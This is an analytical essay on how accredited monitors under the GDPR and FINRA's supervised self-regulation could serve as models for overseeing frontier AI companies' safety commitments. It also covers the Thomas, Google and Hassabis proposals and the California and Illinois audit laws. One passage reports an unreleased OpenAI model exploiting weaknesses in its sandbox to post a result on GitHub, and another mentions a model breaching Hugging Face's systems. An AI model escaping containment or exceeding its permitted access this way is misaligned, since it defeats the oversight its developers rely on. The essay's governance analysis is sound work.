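# Industry codes with accredited external monitors as a model for frontier AI safety commitments

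## How a monitored code works, and what frontier AI companies have promised

An industry code is a written set of commitments that several firms agree to follow. In some industries, firms check their own compliance. In others, an outside body called a monitor checks whether each firm follows the code, and a public authority oversees the monitor. Securities brokers in the United States work under this kind of arrangement, and European data protection law allows any industry to adopt one.

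Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made written safety commitments since 2023, and they mostly check their own compliance. During 2026, several of them and officials in the US government took up the idea of a supervised industry body for AI. How well such a body would hold companies to their commitments, compared with the companies themselves or a government agency, depends a good deal on how it works. A body described as providing "independent oversight" may be able to close a company, or may only be able to write to it.

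### Who writes, who checks, who punishes, who can overrule

Those four questions separate the main forms of regulation. Under self-regulation, the firms or their association write the rules and check their own compliance. The only punishment is what members are willing to impose on one another, usually a reprimand or expulsion, and no public authority approves or supervises the arrangement. Under direct regulation, a public authority writes the rules, checks compliance and punishes violations, and a firm that objects has to go to court or to the legislature.

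Co-regulation lies between the two. A private body writes or enforces the rules, but under a law that lets a public authority approve, supervise or replace it. The backstop is the public power that applies if the private body fails, such as the authority's own inspections and fines.

Common labels do not always match these definitions. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers and describes itself in its *Key Statistics* as a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, uses the more exact term "supervised" SRO and lists its key features as mandatory membership, industry funding and an agency that can direct or veto what the organization does. Under the definitions above, this arrangement is co-regulation.

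### A code under European data protection law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), sets general duties for organizations that handle personal data. Article 40 lets an industry spell out what those duties mean for its own work. A trade association drafts a code, which might cover how members inform the public, protect children's data or report breaches. It submits the draft to the national data protection authority, which enforces the GDPR. If the authority finds the safeguards sufficient, it approves, registers and publishes the code. A code that covers data processing in several member states also needs an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Amendments need the same approval as the original code.

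Every such code must provide for monitoring. Under Article 41 of the same European Union regulation, the authority accredits the monitor by formally finding that it is independent and competent, and can later withdraw that finding. The candidate must show that it has expertise in the code's subject and no conflicts of interest. It also needs working procedures for deciding which firms are eligible, checking them after they join, and handling complaints in a way the public can follow.

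National authorities set the detailed requirements. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, in its *NL accreditation requirements for GDPR code of conduct monitoring bodies* (2021), would not treat a monitor as financially independent if a member under investigation could escape a sanction by withholding its contribution. The length of the monitor's mandate must not allow concern about renewal to impair its work. The monitor may not sell members services that would compromise its independence. It may be part of the association that owns the code if it can prove its separation through measures such as information barriers and separate reporting lines.

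An accredited monitor checks a firm's eligibility before the firm joins the code, then follows an audit plan and investigates complaints. The Dutch list of possible sanctions doesn't include fines, but ranges from training and warnings, through a report to the firm's own board, to suspension or exclusion from the code.

Exclusion from a GDPR code is a mild penalty on its own, because joining is voluntary and a firm that leaves can stay in business. An excluded firm still faces pressure because the GDPR continues to bind it, the monitor must tell the authority about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and the authority keeps all its powers to investigate and fine. The authority must also revoke the monitor's accreditation if the monitor stops meeting the requirements or its own actions infringe the GDPR.

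### A supervised organization in American finance

Brokers in the United States have much less choice. The U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* bars a registered broker from trading most securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. The main exception is for a broker that trades only on a stock exchange it belongs to. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, can grant others. FINRA had 3,184 member firms in 2025, with 639,723 registered representatives working for them.

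FINRA writes the rules, examines members and disciplines them, jobs that the GDPR splits between the association and the monitor. Under the U.S. Code's statute on securities associations, members must have fair representation in choosing the directors, and at least one director must represent investors and the companies that issue securities, with no tie to a broker. FINRA goes well past that minimum; Thomas counts 12 public governors on its board and 10 from the industry. The association must also have a fair disciplinary procedure and sanctions that range from censure and fines to expulsion. Expulsion from FINRA is more serious than exclusion from a GDPR code because, with some exceptions, a broker has no right to do business without membership.

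The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* gives the SEC broad powers over such a body, starting with its rules. FINRA must file each proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comment. The SEC then has 45 days, or up to 90 with an extension, to approve the change, reject it or open proceedings, which can last until 240 days after publication. If the SEC misses a deadline, the law treats the change as approved. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them.

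The SEC must approve a rule change that is consistent with the securities laws, so it cannot reject one merely because it would have written something else. But it can itself "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the organization's rules through a public rulemaking.

FINRA also reports its final sanctions to the SEC, which can review them on its own initiative or at the request of the person sanctioned. The SEC can uphold, reduce or cancel a penalty, or send the case back, but it cannot increase the penalty, so the review protects members from harsh penalties more than it protects investors from lenient ones. If FINRA is too lenient, the SEC can suspend or revoke a broker's registration itself. If FINRA fails without reasonable excuse to enforce the rules, the SEC can censure it, limit its activities, suspend it for up to a year or revoke its registration. The SEC can also remove FINRA officers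 and directors who neglect their duties.

Neither model gives the private body final authority. The legal text does not establish how well either model has worked in practice.

### What the AI companies have promised

The first joint promises came in July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further, each promising to publish a framework setting thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the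 risk below them. Governments hosted and announced both sets of commitments, but took no power to approve what the companies wrote or to punish a company that fell short.

This led to the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) counted 12 companies with one by May 2025 in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. The frameworks typically cover catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI.

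OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It counts a harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards against the severe risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

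In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI promised that, if a model reached this level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards.

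On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet a new, stricter set of security controls and continued the rest. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

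A strict reader would say that OpenAI broke its promise to halt, because work on Astra continued after August 7 whenever it passed the new controls. The two-week pause does not quite answer this objection, because OpenAI ties it to a separate event, a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by a different OpenAI model. A more lenient reader would point out that on August 7 OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical, and that the halt was only meant to last until the company had specified adequate standards, which it was by then writing and applying. The lenient reading seems to fit the wording better, but it also shows how little the promise requires, since a company can end the halt by specifying standards that it alone judges to be adequate. OpenAI clearly did slow down, which it said greatly hurt its research, but it also decided for itself what the promise meant and whether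 it had kept it.

It could also change the promise. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the framework's thresholds. There may be good reasons for that, as April 2025 is a long time ago in this field. But a trade association that wanted to amend a GDPR code at such a moment would need the authority's approval, and FINRA would have to file the change with the SEC. By November, OpenAI was setting out its safeguards stage by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release.

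Anthropic has also changed its policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of the policy, which it calls a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). This version has a table of capability thresholds and the protections for each, which the company offers as recommendations for the whole industry.

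### The roles that nobody fills

Set beside the two working models, the AI arrangements have several vacancies.

| Role | GDPR code | FINRA | AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the rules | Trade association | FINRA | Each company, for itself |
| Approves the rules and changes to them | Data protection authority | SEC | No outside body |
| Decides who takes part | Each firm | Federal law, for nearly all brokers | Mostly each company; some new laws require a framework |
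| Checks compliance | Accredited monitor | FINRA's examiners | Company staff, plus any reviewers the company invites |
| Punishes breaches | Monitor, by suspension or exclusion; authority, for breaches of the GDPR | FINRA, up to expulsion; SEC | Nobody under the framework itself; some new laws add penalties |
| Overrules or removes the checker | Data protection authority | SEC | No outside body |

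State and EU laws have begun to fill a few of these gaps through direct regulation, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The largest gap is the lack of a monitor. The closest equivalent is a compliance review, in which an outside party assesses whether a company followed its own framework. According to Homewood and colleagues, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed by 2025 to commission such reviews. These reviewers work at the company's invitation, have no accreditation from any authority, and cannot suspend anyone.

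A GDPR monitor applies one text to every member (top row of the table), whereas a monitor for frontier AI would face a dozen texts with different thresholds and different definitions of harm. Some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released. The monitor could report publicly that company A had kept its promises and company B had not, even though B's promises were stricter. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and how the company carries it out are good enough to contain the risk. Under the GDPR, the authority considers adequacy before the monitor starts work, but a compliance reviewer in AI would start with whatever the company had chosen to write.

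### What would show that a monitor works

When joining a monitored code is voluntary, comparing members with non-members can easily mislead about the monitor's effect, because the firms that join were different to begin with. The observed gap combines the change the monitor causes in its members with the gap that would have existed without a monitor.

A hypothetical example illustrates how large this effect can be. Suppose that careful firms, which would break 5 percent of their commitments with or without a code, join because they would have to change little. Careless firms, which break 20 percent, stay out. Even if the monitor does nothing, the members' breach rate is 15 percentage points lower. Now suppose instead that the code attracts firms that want a good reputation because they have something to hide, a pattern called adverse selection. These firms would break 20 percent of their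 commitments without the monitor, but break 15 percent with it. Firms that don't need the reputation stay out and break 10 percent. The monitor has cut members' breaches by a quarter, but firms in the code still break more of their commitments than firms outside it.

Better evidence comes from following the same firms over time and checking whether those that joined improved more than those that did not over the same years. This comparison can still mislead if firms tend to join just when they have already decided to clean up. It is more reliable when someone other than the firm decides who gets a monitor. A law might require monitors for firms above a certain size, so that researchers can compare firms just above the threshold with firms just below it, or an authority might assign inspections at random. Compulsory membership, as with FINRA, removes the selection problem because firms don't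 choose whether to join, but it leaves almost no non-members for comparison.

A diligent monitor finds violations that used to go unnoticed, so recorded breaches can rise while real ones fall. Researchers therefore need a measure that does not come from the monitor, such as injuries, toxic releases, customer losses or the findings of a separate inspectorate. They also need to track the promises themselves, because if firms that expect an outside check respond by promising less, compliance rises without making anyone safer. OpenAI and Anthropic made their 2026 revisions without an accredited monitor, so the revisions are not evidence of that effect, but they do show how freely a company can change the text a monitor would measure it against.

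There is little direct evidence on how outside reviews affect compliance in frontier AI. Homewood and colleagues judge that such reviews are likely to increase compliance, based on research from other settings, which found, for instance, that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. This research makes the claim plausible, but it does not show that a company under heavy commercial pressure would delay a valuable model because a reviewer objected. There are also too few companies, only a dozen or so, to settle the question statistically. The most telling evidence from AI would probably be single cases that somebody can trace from start to finish, in which a reviewer finds a breach that the company's own staff had missed or excused, and the company then holds back a training run it was about to start.

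## The case for a self-regulatory organization supervised by government

One new organization could take on most of the roles that nobody fills in frontier AI, from approving the rules to punishing breaches. In April, Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, called on Congress to make every frontier developer join a supervised SRO, as brokers must join FINRA. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) linked to Thomas's article and took up the structure in June, calling it a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded "Standards Body" in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Days later, news broke of a plan inside the Trump administration for a new regulator, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.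 The regulator would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

The government's actions strongly influenced the timing of Hassabis's proposal. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment and at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The companies wanted rules they could plan around. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed Hassabis's idea, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. Support from future members makes the plan easier to carry out, but it doesn't indicate that the body would be strict with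 them.

### Why an industry body, and why a supervised one

Thomas argues that a company that spends longer on safety tests releases its model later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs to fund the next one. Anthropic gave this reason for loosening its commitments, saying that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If membership in the self-regulatory organization were mandatory, every rival would have to meet the same standard, so a company would lose less by being cautious. Congress could also exempt members from antitrust law when they coordinate on safety. Because a catastrophe could do more damage than any company can pay for, Thomas wants models checked before release rather than relying on the courts afterwards.

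These arguments support binding rules in general, and a federal agency could end the free-riding just as well by imposing the same rules on every company. The case for an industry body in particular rests on knowledge, pay and speed. Company staff know how they trained and tested a model, and much of that is secret or exists only in their heads. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which the civil service cannot match. Rules also go out of date quickly. In a podcast interview (Frazier and Walker, *Scaling Laws*, 2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, pointed out that a law can stay fixed for years while models advance every few months.

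Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency pay high salaries, collect industry fees and skip slow procedures. Thomas concedes this, but argues that Congress has never combined these features in a direct regulator and has repeatedly done so for SROs. That is a fair point about what Congress tends to do, although some agencies have some of these features. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, runs on fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale, though its salaries are far below $1 million.

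An industry body on its own would be prone to capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. The supervisor is meant to prevent this by approving the rules, hearing appeals and punishing the SRO if it neglects its duties. Thomas also wants to protect the SRO from the government, and relies on its nonprofit board to do so. Since the decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but he could not dismiss the board's members. The protection is only partial, because a politically controlled supervisor could still veto rules and board candidates.

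The supervisor would also need enough experts to tell a good rule from a weak one, but the government's trouble hiring experts is a main reason for having an SRO. Thomas would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported in July that CAISI's director had resigned after about three months and that the office had apparently lost influence in a power struggle within the administration. Reviewing rules presumably takes fewer specialists than writing them, but an agency in this condition might approve whatever the SRO sent it.

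### The design, part by part

Thomas worked out the institutional details in July and changed several of the April ones. Google and Hassabis are much briefer.

| Part | Thomas, July version | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A new agency within Commerce, built from CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government, agency not named |
| Who counts as frontier | Developers above a computing threshold, for now | Same threshold as a stopgap, then a capability test | Labs whose models reach set benchmark scores |
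| Board | Independent majority | Independent and industry directors | Independent experts and open-source representatives, among others |
| Before release | Mandatory safety tests | Company attests that it followed its own framework | Voluntary review, later a mandatory pass |
| Funding | Levy on compute providers | Industry | Mostly industry |

Thomas would begin with any company that has a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Only a handful of models on the market reach that threshold. It measures the scale of training, which is a poor guide to what a model can do, so Thomas and Google would both replace it with a test of capability. The proposals differ on who should write that test. Thomas would have the supervisor write it, because existing members have an interest in drawing the boundary to suit themselves. Hassabis would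 have the Standards Body write it, and Google would accept either the FARO or the federal standards institute, NIST. Thomas seems right, since the boundary determines who bears the costs and who gets a vote.

Thomas's April version gave every company a seat on the board. In the July version, the members would elect a limited number of industry governors, which makes it harder for one firm to push through rules that hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. Hassabis told Axios that he imagines a majority-independent board that includes Turing Award winners. Thomas would rather have people with the temperament of an activist investor, which fits the job better because the governors would approve rules and settle disputes while technical staff drafted the rules. The appointment procedure is harder to defend. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority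 support from both the sitting independent governors and the industry governors. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but this procedure would let the companies block anyone they expect to be tough.

Engineers on loan from the companies would help the staff draft rules, which the board and the supervisor would then have to approve. Because the industry might write one adequate set of rules and stop, Thomas would let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can already make such demands of the electricity grid's SRO, but it cannot punish a poor response. In April Thomas wanted small changes, such as updated test benchmarks, to take effect immediately. For constitutional reasons, the July version requires the supervisor to approve all new rules, which seems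 to give up some of the speed that made an SRO attractive.

Examiners would audit how a company selects data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the developer's own staff would use them. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox, a closed-off test environment, so it could post a result on the public site GitHub. Hassabis asks only for a review shortly before public release, which would have come too late to prevent this.

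A company that disputed a finding would first try to agree on a remedy with the examiners. If that failed, the SRO would issue a formal decision, which the company could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring, and mostly leave large fines and the suspension of released models to the supervisor. If such a body had existed in August, OpenAI could not have decided alone that its safeguards for Astra were good enough. Thomas expects the SRO to enforce its rules partly because members want their rivals scrutinized. But a dozen companies might go easy on one another, since each will face an examination in turn.

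A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas had earlier proposed fees on the AI labs. The levy would make the SRO less dependent on any one developer, and a legal minimum and maximum, set as a share of compute spending, would keep the budget from collapsing or growing without limit. The levy would not completely separate payers from members, because Google both sells compute and builds frontier models.

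Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote or a board seat. American cloud providers could offer a foreign closed model only after the SRO had certified the version they deploy. Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download them and their developers have little reason to cooperate. Thomas would put the burden on the American companies that deploy them. They could use only models on the supervisor's registry, and would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that determined individuals would get around this, but most use is by businesses, which are easier to regulate. Google hopes for agreements under which other governments would automatically accept models that the FARO had verified.

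### How long participation stays voluntary

Hassabis proposes that labs at first voluntarily let the Standards Body examine each new frontier model "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", every frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update its tests, perhaps quarterly, and eventually write secret ones so that labs could not tailor their models to them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

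A trial period has some merit because the tests are new, and a bad one could hold back a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. Kahn also thinks Trump is most likely to accept a voluntary body at arm's length from the government. But the argument from competition counts against a voluntary phase. If a company cannot be careful while its rivals race ahead, it will find it hard to delay a valuable model for a reviewer it is free to ignore. Hassabis counts on the prestige of the title "Frontier Lab" to draw companies in. He does not specify who would decide that the tests were robust, or by when, so the voluntary phase could go on indefinitely. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary model but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Hassabis's wording also makes the 30 days a maximum, although Kahn reports them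 as a minimum.

Thomas considers legislation essential but suggests that, in the interim, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would shield them from antitrust liability. The developers would write testing guidelines, CAISI would approve them, and federal agencies could refuse to buy AI from companies that did not comply. The prospect of losing government business would give companies a stronger reason to join than prestige does.

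Google would ask for less at the start. Each lab would publish its own safety framework, hire an auditor once a year to check whether the lab had followed it, and attest to this before releasing a materially new model. These audits amount to the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe, so a lab with an undemanding framework would pass easily. The lab could respond to the findings before the auditor finalized the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits "voluntary". Labs might later have to submit the models themselves to an audit, but only once the FARO had adopted common standards.

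### Objections to the design

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, accept that a body like FINRA could work, but think the proposals leave the hard choices open. They worry mainly about funding, and compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the securities issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They do not trust an independent majority of governors to solve the problem, because those governors' interests can shift over time. They would instead divide the work, with neutral funding for safety standards, industry funding for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions carrying out the evaluations.

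Thomas's levy answers part of this objection, since no developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. But the same organization would still write the rules and examine its members, and industry money would pay for both. When Frazier and Walker discussed FINRA's troubles, Walker said that a new body should learn from existing ones about its board and incentives, which leaves the rest of the objection largely unanswered.

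Nguyen and colleagues also note that evaluators now see a model only if the company agrees, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. They want agreements that tie several years of funding to access, including access to internal models, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw the funding or the access. A law like the one Thomas wants would prevent this more reliably.

FINRA's examinations do not produce national security secrets, but an AI examiner would soon find some, and its access to every lab's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding in advance which findings to publish, which to give only to the lab and which to classify. Walker responds to such concerns by arguing that a FARO would complement classified government testing. That may keep the most sensitive tests in government hands, but it does not make the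 FARO a less attractive target.

The difficulty of measurement counts most against Hassabis's mandatory phase. Models soon reach the top scores on a benchmark, and a company can change a model after it has passed. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result. Hassabis would replace benchmarks when they are no longer useful and have labs fix critical weaknesses found after release. These measures help, but the main requirement would still be a single test before release. On this point, Google's procedural audits, though weak, may be the more honest starting point.

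Kahn worries more about leniency, and cites critics who accuse FINRA of going easy on large brokerages. Thomas replies that capture threatens every form of regulation, including the present one, in which companies lobby out of public view. The public and the supervisor could also watch a dozen AI companies more closely than FINRA's three thousand brokers. But each company would be far more powerful than a typical broker, as Thomas acknowledges, and that makes capture more likely. Kahn adds that a condition for selling in the United States would not stop another government from building a dangerous model for its own military. None of the proposals would apply directly to such a model.

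### Where the federal plan stands

The administration has so far preferred looser arrangements. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported in June that the president's new order did not require companies to share information about their latest models. When the Bessent plan became public in July, Trump had not yet reviewed it, and outsiders did not know how the body would be funded, what it would test or what the SEC would do. In August the White House reviewed a framework for vetting models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the White House has no plans to publish the framework.

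Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* cites unnamed sources who blame public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. By late September the three were planning a body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That month the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organizations in asking the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards.

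On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. Clayton used to chair the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), so he knows the FINRA model from the supervisor's side. But Trump described the force's work as outreach to AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Hassabis had hoped the Standards Body would be operating before the end of the year. Mandatory membership, on which most of Thomas's argument depends, would still need an act of Congress.

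## The case for licensed independent auditors

Thomas's plan relies on one organization to write the rules and examine every company. Some researchers and legislators would rather have government license several independent auditors and let each AI company hire one. This approach comes closest to the GDPR model, but most of its advocates want someone other than the industry to decide what counts as safe.

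### A market for regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023, since revised). They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and keep them current, while the companies have the skill but lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

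Hadfield and Clark would therefore have government set the outcomes and leave the methods to private regulators. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum accident rate. Government would license businesses or nonprofits as regulators if they could show that their methods achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to buy regulatory services from one of them, but could choose which one and switch later. A regulator could set requirements for its clients, monitor compliance and, with the government's authorization, collect fines. It might also develop its own technology, such as software that scans driving data for behavior likely to cause a crash.

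Government would audit the regulators in turn, for instance by checking whether one regulator's clients have too many accidents, and could suspend, restrict or revoke their licenses. That threat is only realistic if other regulators can take over the clients, so government might have to limit each regulator's market share and make it easy for clients to switch.

For frontier AI, Hadfield and Clark use the example of biological weapons. Government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would decide which applicants' tests give high confidence that a model won't help terrorists produce dangerous toxins, and would revise its requirements as methods improved. This seems a sensible way to start, but it gives up much of what makes the scheme attractive. Government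 can't wait for biological attacks and count them, as it can with car accidents, so the experts would have to judge the companies' methods, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let government do without.

### How to pay for vigilance

A private regulator also needs a reason to look hard for problems. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this with a game-theory model. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. In the main example, a regulator that invests catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time but earns 1 unit less than a regulator that doesn't invest and catches nobody. The AI companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. A company that skips safety work moves faster and is more likely to win the market, but it risks a disaster and, if caught, must slow to half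 the speed of a safe company.

The interesting cases are those in which companies would gain from skipping safety work but society would be better off if they didn't. Suppose that companies in this position behave safely only when they face a good regulator. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for government to pay the regulators:

| Payment scheme | Regulator that invests | Regulator that does not |
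|---|---|---|
| Bounty: 1.2 units for each unsafe company caught | −1, because its clients behave and it catches nobody | 0 |
| "Vigilant": 1.2 units for each client, returned if the regulator misses unsafe behavior | 0.2 | 0, because it loses the payment |

The bounty penalizes a regulator for deterring bad behavior, although it looks efficient because government pays only for results. Under the vigilant scheme, investing is profitable for the regulator as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of doing the job well.

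Bova and colleagues then calculated how 50 regulators and 50 companies would behave over time if they copied their more successful peers. With bounties, regulators stopped investing and companies remained unsafe. With vigilant payments, many but not all regulators invested. Once companies are reliably safe, a regulator can collect the payment without doing the work, and unsafe behavior can return.

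The model is useful mainly as a warning about bounties. Its good result depends on the government being able to discover what a regulator missed. The model also matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. Bova and colleagues expect that, in a real market, companies would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favorably. That would widen the profit gap the government has to cover, and a company with a valuable release at stake might outbid the government.

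Bova and colleagues also compare the market of private regulators with a government regulator that detects unsafe companies equally well. The government regulator deters more unsafe behavior, but it also slows companies down when the risk is low enough that society would prefer speed. Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage of the market, but they find that such overregulation matters little once the harm to outsiders is large enough. If a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, their results seem to favor the government regulator, provided it could match private regulators' skill at detecting unsafe companies, which Hadfield and Clark doubt.

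### What legislators have passed

California considered a voluntary version of this market in 2025. SB 813 would have required the state's attorney general to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified AI models and withdrawn certification from any that fell below their requirements. The bill offered developers who took part protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

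The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show legislators gradually removing that protection. At first, certification was an affirmative defense, which a developer could use to defeat a claim. An amendment weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. In the final law, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case. This is better for victims, who might have lost a valid claim because of a carelessly issued certificate, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer for audits.

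SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. Developers don't have to hire these organizations, which may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. On the same day, according to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

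California has repeatedly considered compulsory audits. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the bill, lists several earlier bills that lost their audit requirements during the legislative process, including SB 53, the state's main frontier AI law. Business groups had objected that AI auditors had no common standards, no professional certification and nobody to discipline them. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how, which SB 813 and AB 1405 are meant to supply.

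In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year.

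The auditor does not need a license from the state. It must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but may not make payment conditional on a particular result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

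Illinois requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied. This is mostly a compliance review, though the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, so officials may receive a report missing important passages.

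California will have state-designated auditors, but developers will not have to hire them. Illinois will require audits, but the auditors will not need a license. A developer could presumably use a California-designated organization for its Illinois audit, but neither law requires this.

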